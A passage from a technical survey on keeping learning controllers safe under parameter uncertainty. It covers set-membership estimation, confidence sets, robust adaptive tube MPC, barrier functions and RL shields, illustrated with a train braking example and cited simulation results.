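The shape of the set that bounds the noise also affects how fast the parameter set shrinks. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the result to noise in any bounded convex set. If that set is a polytope and the noise is uniform, the diameter of the parameter set still shrinks like 1/T. If it is an n-dimensional ball, the bound shrinks only like 1/T^(2/(n+1)), which matches least squares for n = 3 and is worse for larger n. Noise in a ball rarely lands near the limit in a given direction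 because the ball touches a bounding plane at a single point, while a flat face of a polytope has many points close to it. The bound for the ball may be pessimistic, since parameter sets for round noise did only slightly worse in the paper's Boeing simulations than those for noise with flat faces.

### Data that cannot separate the parameters

Repeating the same brake test narrows the range of θ − φ but cannot determine θ or φ separately. If both parameters rise by 0.05, a command of −1 produces the same acceleration. Control engineers exclude such cases with a condition called persistent excitation, which requires the average of (v·z)² over every stretch of a certain length to be at least some fixed positive number for every unit vector v. Using u = −1 every time fails this condition, because z is always (−1, 1) and its dot product with (1, 1)/√2 is zero. A few different commands are enough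 to satisfy the condition for the train.

The robust constraint remains safe when the data are uninformative, because the parameter set stays wide in the directions that the data do not constrain. Performance may not fall either. Full braking depends only on θ − φ, so a controller that only needs to stop does not need to know θ and φ separately.

A common way to get varied data is to add small random changes to the commands. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows when this works for nonlinear systems whose equations are linear in the unknown parameters. The known functions in the equations must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, and neither the noise nor the random changes can be purely discrete. If the system is also stable and the noise limits are tight in the sense described above,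 the set again shrinks like 1/T. Simulations of a pendulum with two unknown parameters and a drone with seven matched this rate.

Musavi and colleagues also give an example where random inputs fail. The next state is a·f(x − 4) + b·u + w, where f is zero for negative inputs and then rises smoothly. The true values of a and b are both 1, the input u lies in [−2, 2], and the noise w lies in [−1, 1]. Starting from zero, the state never exceeds 3, so f(x − 4) is always zero and the measurements provide no information about a. A real-analytic function cannot be zero for all negative inputs and then rise, because if it is zero throughout some region, it is zero everywhere.

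A similar gap can arise when a parameter matters only in rare conditions. If the train has run only on dry track, its data may contain nothing about braking on ice. The set then keeps the full original range for that parameter, and the controller must remain cautious. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control*, note that removing conservatism by learning parameters generally requires persistent excitation, and they propose an adaptive controller for certain systems that avoids this requirement. An informative action may reduce performance, so whether a system should choose actions to learn from them is a separate question.

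### When the noise has no limit

The hard update is unreliable when the errors are Gaussian. If the sensor's standard deviation is 0.025 and the designer treats two standard deviations, 0.05, as a hard limit, each error has a 4.6% chance of exceeding it. After 50 independent measurements, there is about a 90% chance that the system has deleted the true value, which later measurements cannot restore.

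A confidence set avoids this by using all the measurements together. The true value lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, but successive sets need not be nested, because the centre moves with the estimate. For example, the confidence interval for θ − φ might be [0.93, 1.03] after 16 brake tests and [0.92, 1.00] after 25. The second interval is narrower, but its lower end is lower, so the worst-case stopping distance rises from 215.1 to 217.4 m.

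Under Didier and colleagues' rule, the system would keep the first interval here because the second is not inside it. It could instead intersect the two and get [0.93, 1.00], but the intervals' failure probabilities would then add up, unless a single theorem covers all the intervals at once, as one does for Amani and colleagues' ellipsoids.

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, extend set-membership identification to noise without a limit. Instead of limiting each error separately, they limit the average size of all the errors. For a single measured quantity with noise of standard deviation σ, the set contains every θ for which the errors it implies have a root-mean-square size of at most

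σ(1 + κ/√N),

where N is the number of measurements. For Gaussian noise and δ = 0.05, κ is about 3.7. The set therefore allows errors up to 37% above the expected size after 100 measurements, and 3.7% above it after 10,000. The probability of 1 − δ applies to each N separately, so a system that relies on the set at every step still needs a budget for failures.

This set shrinks slowly. The effect of a mistake in θ on the average size of the errors grows with the square of the mistake, so a small mistake barely changes the average. The allowance on the average falls like 1/√N, so the uncertainty in θ falls only like 1/N^(1/4). In simulations of a nonlinear system with three parameters, increasing N from a thousand to ten million reduced the volume of the set about a thousandfold, which matches this rate.

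| Type of set | Guarantee | Size after T observations | Data needed to halve the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, uniform noise in a known polytope | certain if the noise limit is correct | about 1/T | 2 times as much |
| Confidence region from least squares | probability 1 − δ | about 1/√T | 4 times as much |
| Brändle and colleagues' set | probability 1 − δ | about 1/T^(1/4) | 16 times as much |

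Brändle and colleagues' method converges more slowly, but it reveals when the assumed noise level is wrong. If the real noise is larger than assumed, the set eventually becomes empty, and if it is smaller, the set stops shrinking before it reaches a single point. They compared their method with a faster-converging confidence region for linear systems on a simulated oscillator whose noise was 10% larger than assumed. Their set became empty, while the other region gave no sign of a problem, even though it contained the true parameters in only 93% of 100 runs instead of the specified 95%. Chance alone could explain a gap that small, but a region based on too small a noise level will also be too small.

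The warning can come late. With κ = 3.7, errors 10% above the expected size do not empty the set until N reaches about 1,400. Just before that, the set is a tiny region around the least-squares estimate and may already exclude the true parameter. A designer should therefore also treat it as a warning when the set shrinks much faster than the theory predicts.

### When the true value is outside the set

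A system needs an assumption about the noise, however much data it collects. Zanon and Gros (2019) describe this as a fundamental limitation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*. From finitely many observations, a system cannot construct a set guaranteed to contain every future outcome unless the set contains everything or the designer adds an assumption. The error limit E is one such assumption, and SafeOpt's norm bound is another.

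Suppose the train's sensor can be wrong by 0.08, but the designer has set E to 0.05. The true value of θ − φ is 0.88, and the first reading is 0.95. The system calculates that θ − φ lies in [0.90, 1.00] and that the train can stop within 222.2 m, but the train needs 227.3 m. If the next reading is 0.84, the new strip is [0.79, 0.89], which does not overlap the old one. Θ is then empty, which shows that an assumption is false. If the next reading is 0.92 instead, Θ shrinks to [0.90, 0.97], so the estimate looks more certain even though it still excludes the true value.

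A constant bias may never produce an empty set. If the sensor always reads 0.07 too high, with a further random error of up to 0.03, all the readings lie between 0.92 and 0.98. These readings are consistent with the assumed error limit, so Θ shrinks towards [0.93, 0.97], which excludes the true value of 0.88. In the general case described by Brändle and colleagues, a disturbance that is a fixed linear function of the known quantities z has exactly the same effect on the data as a change in the parameters. More data of the same kind can't reveal the difference, but checking the sensor against another instrument can.

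An empty Θ also makes a runtime check unreliable, because every option then satisfies the robust constraint. A shield must therefore test for an empty set separately and respond with a fallback, such as braking based on the original rectangle or a larger one.

The simplest precaution is to set a wider error limit, which makes the system less likely to rule out the true parameter values but leaves some uncertainty permanently. If the errors never exceed 0.05 but the designer sets E to 0.06, the interval for θ − φ never becomes narrower than 0.02, however many tests the train makes. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the set shrinks to a region whose size is at most proportional to how far E exceeds the true bound on the errors.

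They also show how to learn the noise limit from data. The system finds the smallest limit for which at least one parameter value explains every measurement. This estimate can be too low but not too high, so the system adds a margin that shrinks over time. The resulting parameter sets still shrink like 1/T and contain the true value with high probability. But the margin depends on how often the noise comes near its limit and how informative the data are, so the designer needs to know something about both.

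Lopez and colleagues say the error limit can be treated as a tuning parameter that controls how conservative the method is. But a designer who lowers the limit to improve performance loses the guarantee once the limit falls below the largest real error.

If the model has the wrong form, the system's predictions can be wrong even with a perfect sensor. Suppose the brakes heat up during a long stop and slow the train at only 0.85 m/s², although every short test shows 0.95. A full stop then takes about 235 m, more than the predicted maximum of 222.2 m. Didier and colleagues handle such effects by enlarging the disturbance set until it covers the difference between the model and reality. Zanon and Gros likewise treat nonlinear effects as disturbances to a linear model, and accept some conservatism as a result.

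The designer could add an unknown disturbance of up to 0.10 m/s² to the train's model. The brake test would then show only that θ − φ lies in [0.80, 1.10], since the disturbance may have affected the test. The disturbance could also reduce braking during the next stop, so the controller must allow for a braking rate as low as 0.70 m/s². The worst stopping distance is then 285.7 m, the same as before the test under the simpler model.

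### Parameters that drift

Brakes wear out, so a strip that contained the true value last month may not contain it today. The intersection update assumes that the parameter is constant and never restores a deleted value. A system can instead use only recent data, such as the last 20 brake tests. This lets the set follow a slow change, but it limits how narrow the set can become and doesn't fully restore the guarantee. If θ − φ can change by 0.002 between tests, it can move by almost 0.04 within the window, and the oldest strips may exclude its current value.

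Letting Θ grow between measurements restores the guarantee if the designer knows the largest credible rate of drift. Before each update, the system extends the set in every direction by the most the parameters could have changed since the last update. For the train, the interval [0.90, 1.00] grows by 0.002 at each end per stop. After 25 stops without a measurement, it is [0.85, 1.05], and the worst-case stopping distance has risen from 222.2 to 235.3 m.

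If the train measures its braking at every stop, the growth of the interval and the narrowing from new strips eventually balance. With uniform errors of up to 0.05 and brakes that stay constant, the interval settles at an average width of about 0.03. Without the allowance for drift, it would shrink towards zero. The allowance therefore reduces performance even when no drift occurs.

A sudden fault can change a parameter faster than any reasonable drift rate allows. If a brake fails and the braking rate drops from 0.95 to 0.70, the next brake measurement leaves the parameter set empty, which reveals the fault. But the system gets that measurement only when the train brakes, which may be when the train needs its full braking force. A separate sensor for brake pressure could detect the fault earlier.

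When the parameter set grows, it is no longer contained in the earlier set, so an option that passes the robust constraint today may fail it next week without any new evidence against it. A controller that relies on an earlier safe plan remaining safe must therefore account for possible drift when it first makes the plan.

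## How is safety kept for all later steps while the model changes?

An action can satisfy every safety limit now and still leave the system with no safe action later. Suppose the train's only rule were to stay on the track. At 20 m/s with 30 m left, the train is still following the rule, but it will run off the end within two seconds whatever the command. The earlier train examples avoided this problem because g used the whole stopping distance, which covers all motion until the train stands still. Most systems have no such formula, so the controller has to plan ahead, and its plans have to stay safe while new data change the parameter set.

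A system that starts in an invariant set can always stay in it. For the train with its original rectangle of parameters, the states with at least v²/1.4 metres of track left form such a set, because full braking slows the train by at least 0.7 m/s² for every θ and φ. Braking fully over s metres uses up s metres of track but also cuts the worst-case stopping distance by at least s metres, so the train stays in the set.

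Invariant sets are hard to compute for large systems. Didier and colleagues note that general algorithms for systems with uncertain parameters scale poorly, although semidefinite programming can find ellipsoidal sets for linear feedback controllers. MPC can use a small invariant set that is easy to find and accept any state from which a plan can reach it, though a larger set allows shorter plans. For example, a stationary train is safe anywhere on the track. If the controller plans ten seconds ahead and every plan must end with the train at rest, it can guarantee safety only at speeds up to 7 m/s. At 20 m/s it needs a plan of at least 29 seconds.

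A planner has recursive feasibility if a safe plan at one step guarantees that a safe plan will exist at the next.

### Predicting a tube of states

Robust adaptive MPC predicts a tube, a sequence of sets that contain all the states the system could be in at each future step. The controller repeats four operations:

1. It measures the state and deletes the parameter values that the measurement contradicts.
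2. It chooses a plan and a tube that starts at the current state. Each set in the tube must contain every state the system could reach from the previous set, for every θ in Θ and every disturbance within the assumed limit.
3. It requires every set and every planned command to respect the safety limits, and the last set to lie inside an invariant set. A solver handles this requirement together with the choice of plan.
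4. It carries out the first command and starts again.

Suppose the plan is to slow the train from 20 m/s with a constant command of −0.5. Under the best guess, the train loses 0.5 m/s every second, but for other parameters in the rectangle it loses between 0.3 and 0.7. After ten seconds its speed could be anywhere from 13 to 17 m/s, and the range keeps growing.

Feedback keeps the tube narrow. Suppose the controller updates its command once a second and adds 0.5 m/s² of braking for every 1 m/s the train is above its planned speed. The train then never exceeds the plan by more than 0.5 m/s. The planned speed must therefore stay 0.5 m/s below any speed limit, and the planned command must leave 0.25 m/s² of braking in reserve. Control engineers call this constraint tightening. After the brake test that narrowed θ − φ to [0.90, 1.00], the train can exceed its plan by only 0.2 m/s, so the controller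 can plan speeds closer to the limit.

A tube usually doesn't account for θ being the same at every step, so it is too cautious in the same way as the train's simplified guard.

### Why the parameter sets must be nested

Suppose the controller has found a tube for the current set Θₖ. One step later, the real state lies in the tube's second set, because the tube covers every θ in Θₖ, including the true one. The controller can drop the first set, keep the rest of the plan and add a final step that stays inside the invariant set. If Θₖ₊₁ lies inside Θₖ, this shifted plan covers every remaining θ, so at least one safe plan exists. The same argument applies at every later step, provided the invariant set is valid for every θ in the original set Θ₀.

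New parameter values can invalidate the safety argument. In the earlier brake tests, a new confidence interval raised the worst-case stopping distance from 215.1 to 217.4 m. A train at 20 m/s with 216 m left has a safe plan under the old interval, but under the new one the controller can no longer prove that the same brakes will stop it in time.

If the parameters drift at a limited rate, the controller can plan for a state five steps ahead, for example, by enlarging the current parameter set by five steps of drift. The next parameter set may then extend beyond the current one, but not beyond what the plan already covers. The invariant set at the end of the plan must remain invariant for every value the parameters could ever reach.

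*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) keeps its confidence sets nested by intersecting each new set with the previous one. It also drops the usual assumption that the designer can supply a set Θ₀ containing the true parameters. Before the controller takes over, the system collects data under partly random inputs, and least squares gives an estimate with an error bound. Each confidence set is a box enclosing the possible parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, every box contains the true parameters, so the argument with the shifted plan holds for the whole run.

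The designer must still know at least an upper limit on the size of the true parameter matrix, because the error bound includes it. The safety guarantee starts only when the controller takes over, and the controller must keep adding small random inputs, which widen the tube. In the paper's one simulation, an unstable system with two states met all its limits. A single run can show that the planner finds usable plans with a learned set, but it isn't enough to test a failure probability.

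### Simpler tubes and wider margins

The exact set of reachable states can gain corners at every step, so most planners enclose it in copies of one fixed shape. The planner chooses only the centre and size of each copy, and the sequence of copies is called a homothetic tube. A shape with more faces can fit the reachable states more closely, but it also adds constraints.

The direct method checks every corner of each set in the tube against every corner of Θ. If both are boxes, a system with 6 states and 2 parameters has 256 combinations per step, while one with 16 states and 7 parameters has about 8.4 million. Didier and colleagues avoid this growth by enclosing Θ in a cube and predicting the centre of the tube using the parameters at the cube's centre. The cube makes the planner more cautious because it gives every parameter as wide a range as the least certain one.

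With this formulation, each step took an average of 6 milliseconds for the smaller system and 340 milliseconds for the larger one. The simulated controllers issued a command every 200 milliseconds, so computation for the larger system was too slow for real-time use on that computer.

The feedback rule can be another source of conservatism. Most tube methods use commands of the form Kx plus a planned correction, with a single gain K that must stabilise the system for every θ in Θ₀. Such a gain may not exist. Suppose the next state is 2x + bu, where u is the command and b lies somewhere in [0.5, 2]. The rule u = Kx stabilises this system only if 2 + bK lies between −1 and 1. K must then lie between −6 and −2 if b = 0.5, but between −1.5 and −0.5 if b = 2, so no single K works for both.

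*Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) aims to remove the need for a common gain. The controller chooses K for the current parameter estimate and treats the gap between the estimate and the true system as an extra disturbance. As Θ shrinks, it recomputes the gain, the invariant set and the shape of the tube. Before switching gains, it checks that the switch cannot increase a measure of the remaining cost. If the check fails or the new problem has no solution, the controller returns to the old estimate, for which the shifted plan still works.

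In a simulation with two states, this method produced a smaller tube than a robust controller with a fixed tube, and it brought the state to its target faster and with a lower value of the control objective. But the simulation does not test the main theoretical claim, because a single feedback gain stabilizes every system in its parameter set. With K = (0.12, −0.3) and no disturbance, 0.72x₁² + x₂² falls at every step for every system in the set.

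The method's assumptions also imply that a common gain exists, because the initial gain must keep some set invariant even when the model error over all of Θ₀ is treated as a disturbance. Such a gain stabilises every system in Θ₀, so the method cannot handle the doubling example either. The method no longer needs a single quadratic function to prove stability for all of Θ₀, but this is a smaller improvement than removing the common gain. The simulation gives better support for letting the tube shrink as data arrive, although Dey and Bhasin leave the computational burden of recomputing all these sets to future work.

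The tube methods described so far all assume that the controller can measure the whole state. A train might measure its position but have to estimate its speed. If the estimate is 20 m/s but could be 0.5 m/s too low, the train needs 300.2 m to stop in the worst case instead of 285.7 m. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) handles such systems with an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state from the available measurements. The observer also jointly narrows the sets of possible parameters and initial states.

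The planner then tightens its constraints twice, once for errors in the estimated state and once for errors in predicting how the estimate will change. The proof of recursive feasibility requires the tightened constraints to leave some permitted states at the start. If the initial uncertainty is too large, the controller has no safe plan to start learning from.

### A filter that plans ahead

Didier and colleagues use the tube planner as a safety filter for any learned controller. The filter replaces each proposed command with the closest command that can start a safe tube.

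If the filter can't find a new plan at some step, it follows the last successful plan to its end and then hands over to a backup controller. The final set therefore doesn't have to be invariant. The backup controller must be able to keep the system within its limits when starting from that set, but the system may leave the set. This sometimes lets a designer define the set from expert knowledge instead of computing an invariant one.

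Past plans can also enlarge the final set. If the filter once found a safe plan from some state, that plan remains safe as Θ shrinks, so later plans can end at that state. When the planning problem is convex, weighted averages of such states are safe too, because the filter can average their plans.

Didier and colleagues tested the filter on simulated chains of masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness. The learned controller started with random settings and trained during the 30-second run. The table gives the share of states within the limits from which each filter could find a safe plan.

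| Filter | 3 masses | 8 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, which treats unknown stiffness as a disturbance | 38% | could not be computed |
| Adaptive filter before learning | 62% | 24% |
| Adaptive filter after 30 seconds | 75% | 48% |
| The same, with past plans added to the final set | 79% | 53% |

No filter could reach 100%, because a mass at the edge of its range and moving outwards cannot stop in time. With three masses, the adaptive filter prevented all violations and overrode the learned controller less often than the earlier method. Learning helped more with eight masses, where seven unknown springs had made the initial filter much more cautious.

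Zanon and Gros instead use reinforcement learning to adjust the settings of a robust MPC controller, such as its cost function. The commands come directly from safe plans, so they need no separate filter. Each adjustment must keep the assumed set of disturbances large enough to explain the transitions observed so far. New settings, like a new confidence interval, can also leave the current state without a safe plan, so a controller should adopt them only after finding a plan that is safe under them.

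### Barrier functions with a margin for parameter error

A control barrier function can keep a system safe without planning several steps ahead. The designer chooses a function h that is at least 0 in every safe state, and the controller limits how fast h may fall. For example, let h be the gap between an aircraft's pitch rate and a limit of 50 degrees per second, and suppose h may fall by at most 10h per second. When the gap is 10 degrees per second, the pitch rate may rise by at most 100 degrees per second each second. When the gap is 1, it may rise by at most 10, and at the limit it must not rise.

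Checking this condition takes little computation, but the designer has to find a function for which some command always satisfies it. A simple choice for the train is to keep its speed below 0.035 times the remaining distance. At speeds up to 20 m/s, this never requires more than 0.7 m/s² of braking, which the train can always achieve. But at 20 m/s the rule requires 571 m of track, twice the 285.7 m that the train needs to stop in the worst case.

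When the parameters are unknown, the controller may misjudge how fast h is falling. Lopez and colleagues therefore keep h above a margin of

½ϑᵀΓ⁻¹ϑ,

where ϑ contains the largest possible error in each parameter, and Γ sets how fast the controller adjusts its parameter estimates. The proof subtracts from h a penalty of the same form for the actual parameter error. If that error makes h fall faster than expected, the adjustment rule reduces the penalty by the same amount. The difference therefore stays at or above 0, and so does h.

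Faster adjustment allows a smaller margin but can make the controller behave badly. Lopez and colleagues prefer to reduce ϑ with set-membership identification. Because the parameter ranges can only narrow, the margin never grows, and the system stays safe throughout. The range update can run outside the control loop because safety does not depend on receiving it promptly.

Lopez and colleagues simulated an aircraft beginning a half loop with two unknown aerodynamic parameters, with ranges 0.7 and 4 wide. With Γ = 20 and angles in radians, the formula gives an initial margin of about 24 degrees per second, almost half the permitted pitch rate. The ranges narrowed by 63% and 90.5% during the manoeuvre, which reduces the margin to about 0.3 degrees per second. The aircraft reached at most 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. An earlier adaptive barrier method also kept the aircraft safe, but its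 commands oscillated rapidly.

In a second test, the aircraft followed a gentle wave, and the ranges for the two parameters narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3% because the motion provided less information about the first parameter. The theory does not yet cover external disturbances such as gusts.

### Changing the target instead of the command

A reference governor protects a system by changing the target it gives to an existing controller. Suppose the train's cruise control can overshoot a change in target speed by up to 10% of the change. The train is travelling at 15 m/s and the speed limit is 20 m/s. A target of 20 could take the train to 20.5 m/s, so the governor first sets the target to 19.5 and raises it later. If the present target is safe for every θ, the governor can always keep it, and this remains true as Θ shrinks. An action governor corrects the command instead of the target.

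Fisher and colleagues use a similar idea to reduce conservatism without needing data that identify the parameters. Their controller makes the real system follow a reference model, a simulated system that behaves as the designer wants. The tracking error between the two shrinks to zero even if the parameter estimates never become correct.

Their first method, the error-based safety buffer, changes the reference model's target to keep the model far enough from the safety limit that the tracking error cannot push the real system past it. As the error vanishes, the buffer shrinks to a small size the designer chooses. The method assumes the designer knows how strongly the control inputs act. The safe region must also be wide enough for the initial tracking error. In the main simulation, the relevant width was 2.00 and the error could be at most 1.41, so the method could be used.

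Their second method, the error-based safety filter, removes both requirements. Far from the safety limit, the filter treats the real system as if it already behaved like the reference model. Close to the limit, it uses the worst-case parameters in Θ, and in between it blends the two. Both methods require the unknown parameters to affect the system through the same channels as the control inputs.

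Fisher and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring that had to follow a target into a round pillar without hitting the pillar. The stiffness and damping were unknown. Two earlier barrier methods, including that of Lopez and colleagues, kept a distance from the pillar that depended on the width of the parameter ranges. Both new methods came closer, and got closer still as the tracking error fell. When the mass was also unknown, the earlier methods became more cautious, while the error-based filter again came closer.

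The filter's commands switched rapidly back and forth at 100 updates per second. Either shorter time steps or set-membership identification removed the problem. Set-membership identification also made the method of Lopez and colleagues much less conservative. The new methods still followed the target more closely, but the comparison suggests that their advantage is greatest when the data provide little information about the parameters.

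Neither new method accounts for limits on the control inputs. For example, a train's controller may calculate that the train must slow down at 1.5 m/s² when its brakes can provide only 0.7 m/s².

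## What happens when reinforcement learning agents are held to the robust constraint?

A reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is dangerous mostly by taking it. At first it chooses almost at random, and it lowers its estimate of an action's value only after the action has reduced its reward. Penalising accidents does not reliably prevent them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained agents to visit checkpoints near a simulated gravity well. Despite a strong penalty for crashing, agents without a shield learned policies that crashed in 99.2% of episodes, because the rewards collected along the way outweighed the penalty.

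A shield enforces safety outside the learning algorithm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. A post-shield replaces the agent's proposed action if it fails a safety check, as predictive filters do. A pre-shield checks the actions first and lets the agent choose only among those that pass. Both need a model of the system, but the agent usually starts without an accurate one. Some researchers keep the unknown parameters continuous and prove safety with algebra, while others estimate the transition probabilities of a model with finitely many states.

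### A safety proof with symbols for the unknowns

In the method of Feng and colleagues, an expert proves safety once, before the system runs, with letters in place of the bounds on the unknown quantities. For the train, let θ₋ be a lower bound on θ, φ₊ an upper bound on φ, and B the strength of full braking. The train can then always slow at a rate of at least b = θ₋B − φ₊. The proof rests on the condition that defined the train's invariant set, with b in place of 0.7 m/s². Feng and colleagues call this condition the invariant:

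b > 0 and v²/(2b) ≤ track left.

The expert has to prove four statements, using a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion:

- While the invariant holds, the train has not passed the end of the track.
- If the invariant holds and the controller issues a permitted command, the invariant still holds at the next decision.
- Whenever the invariant holds, at least one command is permitted.
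- Tightening a bound never turns a state that satisfies the invariant into one that violates it.

While the train runs, the shield only has to put the current parameter bounds into the formula, with no new proof. If measurements raise θ₋ from 0.8 to 0.9 and lower φ₊ from 0.1 to 0.05, b rises from 0.7 to 0.85 m/s², and the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s drops from 285.7 to 235.3 m. The fourth statement ensures that learning can only add to what the shield permits, just as nested parameter sets ensure this in MPC.

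The unknown can also be a function. In another version of the train example, the slope of the track varies, and f(x) is the unknown acceleration that the slope causes at position x. The designer assumes a Lipschitz constant k for f, so a measurement at one place also bounds f everywhere else, as in LoSBO.

### A budget for statistical error

Suppose the train measures f at positions x₁, …, xₙ and gets readings y₁, …, yₙ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For any nonnegative weights λᵢ that add up to 1, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

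f(x) ≤ Σλᵢ(yᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σz√(Σλᵢ²),

where a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z with probability ε. Averaging many readings shrinks the last term but brings in readings from farther away. For example, let σ be 0.1 m/s², k be 0.0005 m/s² per metre, and ε be 10⁻⁸, which makes z about 5.6. The train takes a reading every 20 m. If it uses only the reading at its current position, it must add a margin of 0.56 m/s². Averaging the last 15 readings reduces the total allowance for noise and distance to 0.21, but averaging the last 100 raises it again to 0.55.

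A separate program, the inference policy, decides when to compute a new bound, which readings to average and how much of the safety budget to use. Feng and colleagues let the agent learn this policy, because a poor choice can only waste budget or leave the bounds loose. But the policy must not have access to the values of the readings. If it took 20 readings in one place and used only the most favourable, a nominal error probability of 0.1% would become about 2%.

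The shield may use a reading several times within one inference cycle, but never reuses it in a later one. If a lucky reading tightens the bound and the shield therefore lets the train accelerate, the train's new speed carries information about that reading. A policy that sees the speed could then favour lucky readings without seeing their values.

With a safety budget of 10⁻⁷ and an error probability of 10⁻⁸ per update, the shield can update its bounds ten times. After that, the bounds stay fixed, and the agent can keep learning under them indefinitely.

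The main theorem is that if a run starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, with correct initial bounds, then with probability at least 1 − ε, every state in the run is safe. Here ε is the total error budget. The individual error probabilities add up to at most ε, and if none of the errors occurs, the invariant holds at every step. The theorem holds for any agent, provided the real system obeys the assumed equations and noise distribution.

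### Crashes and returns in four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two train problems, a river crossing, and aircraft collision avoidance. They ran one of the train problems in two settings. The return is the total reward in an episode. The non-adaptive shield kept its initial bounds, but its agent still received the improved estimates, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the shield use them. All figures are averages over three training runs.

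| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, non-adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield | Test crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train hauling goods over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, slopes change quickly | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train on varied tracks, slopes change slowly | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
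| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Agents with either shield never crashed in training or testing. In the aircraft problem, the non-adaptive shield reduced the return by 2.2, and adapting the bounds recovered 2.1 of that. For the train on the hill, adapting the bounds recovered only about half of the loss.

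In the river problem, the robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. With the non-adaptive shield it could never cross, because that shield did not take the discovery of the bridge into account. In the aircraft problem, the agent doesn't know whether the other pilot follows the standard avoidance rules. The adaptive shield treats the other aircraft as hostile until the evidence shows otherwise, and then permits gentler manoeuvres.

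The absence of crashes is weaker evidence of safety than the theorem. The budget was 10⁻³ for the train on the hill and 10⁻⁷ per episode elsewhere, and three runs are too few to test probabilities that small. The simulators were also built to satisfy the shield's assumptions, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a real train doesn't follow the modeled equations. They do show how much the shield reduces performance.

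Shielding adds little computation, taking up 14.3% of training time for the train on the hill and 2.5% to 7.2% in the other problems. The larger burden is the expert's time. Across all the case studies, the method generated 32 statements to prove. Software proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. Someone must still devise the invariant, which may be hard for systems less familiar than a train.

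### Inferring hidden parameters with a neural network

Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, replace the expert's equations with a learned model. Their robots have hidden parameters, such as mass or friction, that change from one episode to the next. Before deployment, they train neural networks g₁, …, gₖ on data from many versions of the robot. The predicted next state is then

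b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a),

where s is the current state and a the action. The robot fits the coefficients b₁, …, bₖ to its recent experience by least squares, which is fast enough to repeat during operation. A heavier robot gets different coefficients, and both the agent and the shield use them without any retraining.

The shield first checks whether the robot is so far from every obstacle that no single action could cause a collision. If it isn't, the shield draws several candidate actions from the agent's policy, predicts the next state for each, and rejects any whose predicted clearance is smaller than a margin for prediction error. Conformal prediction sets this margin from past errors. With 99 past errors and a target of 95%, for example, it uses the 95th smallest. The next error then has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin, provided that it is exchangeable with the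 past ones, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Conditions change as the robot moves, so Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the margin.

This check uses the best estimate with an added margin rather than covering all parameters in a consistent set. It also covers only one step ahead, so a train that is still on the track but can no longer stop would pass. To keep the robot out of such situations, Kwon and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours actions with low long-term cost. Among policies that never violate the constraint, this term doesn't change which one is best.

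The safety requirement is weaker too, since it limits only the long-run share of unsafe steps. With a limit of 1% and 20 steps per second, a robot could be unsafe for one step every five seconds on average. But the method needs no equations. In standard simulated robot tasks, it produced significantly fewer violations than the methods Kwon and colleagues compared it with, including when hidden parameters were outside the training range.

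### Building an interval MDP from counts

If the system has finitely many states and actions, its unknown parameters are the transition probabilities. These are still continuous, since each can be any number between 0 and 1. An interval MDP gives a range for each probability, calculated from counts of observed transitions.

Suppose a robot on ice tries the same action 1,000 times in the same state and falls into a hole 20 times. The best estimate of the risk is 2%. If the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer accepts a 10% chance that any interval is wrong, each interval may fail with probability δ = 0.0001. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of

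√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

on either side of the estimate after N trials. Here the margin is 7 percentage points, so the risk could be anything up to 9%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which follows from the exact binomial distribution. It gives a much narrower range, from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

To check an action, the shield needs the worst probabilities the intervals allow. They must add up to 1, so it can't simply set each one to its most harmful limit. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, to a ledge with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and into a hole with probability between 0 and 0.1. From the ledge, the robot can still reach the goal safely with probability 0.8. The shield starts with the lower limits, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, which leaves 0.2 to assign. It assigns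 0.1 to the hole, the most that interval allows, and the other 0.1 to the ledge. The worst-case probability of reaching the goal is therefore 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.86. A shield that requires 0.9 blocks the action, although the best-case probability is 0.98.

The value for the ledge comes from the same calculation one step later. An algorithm repeats this calculation for every state until the values stop changing, each time assuming the agent takes the safest action and the probabilities are the worst allowed. Like the bound for the delivery robot in the wind, the result can be too pessimistic if one parameter, such as friction, affects many states.

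### Transitions that never appear in the data

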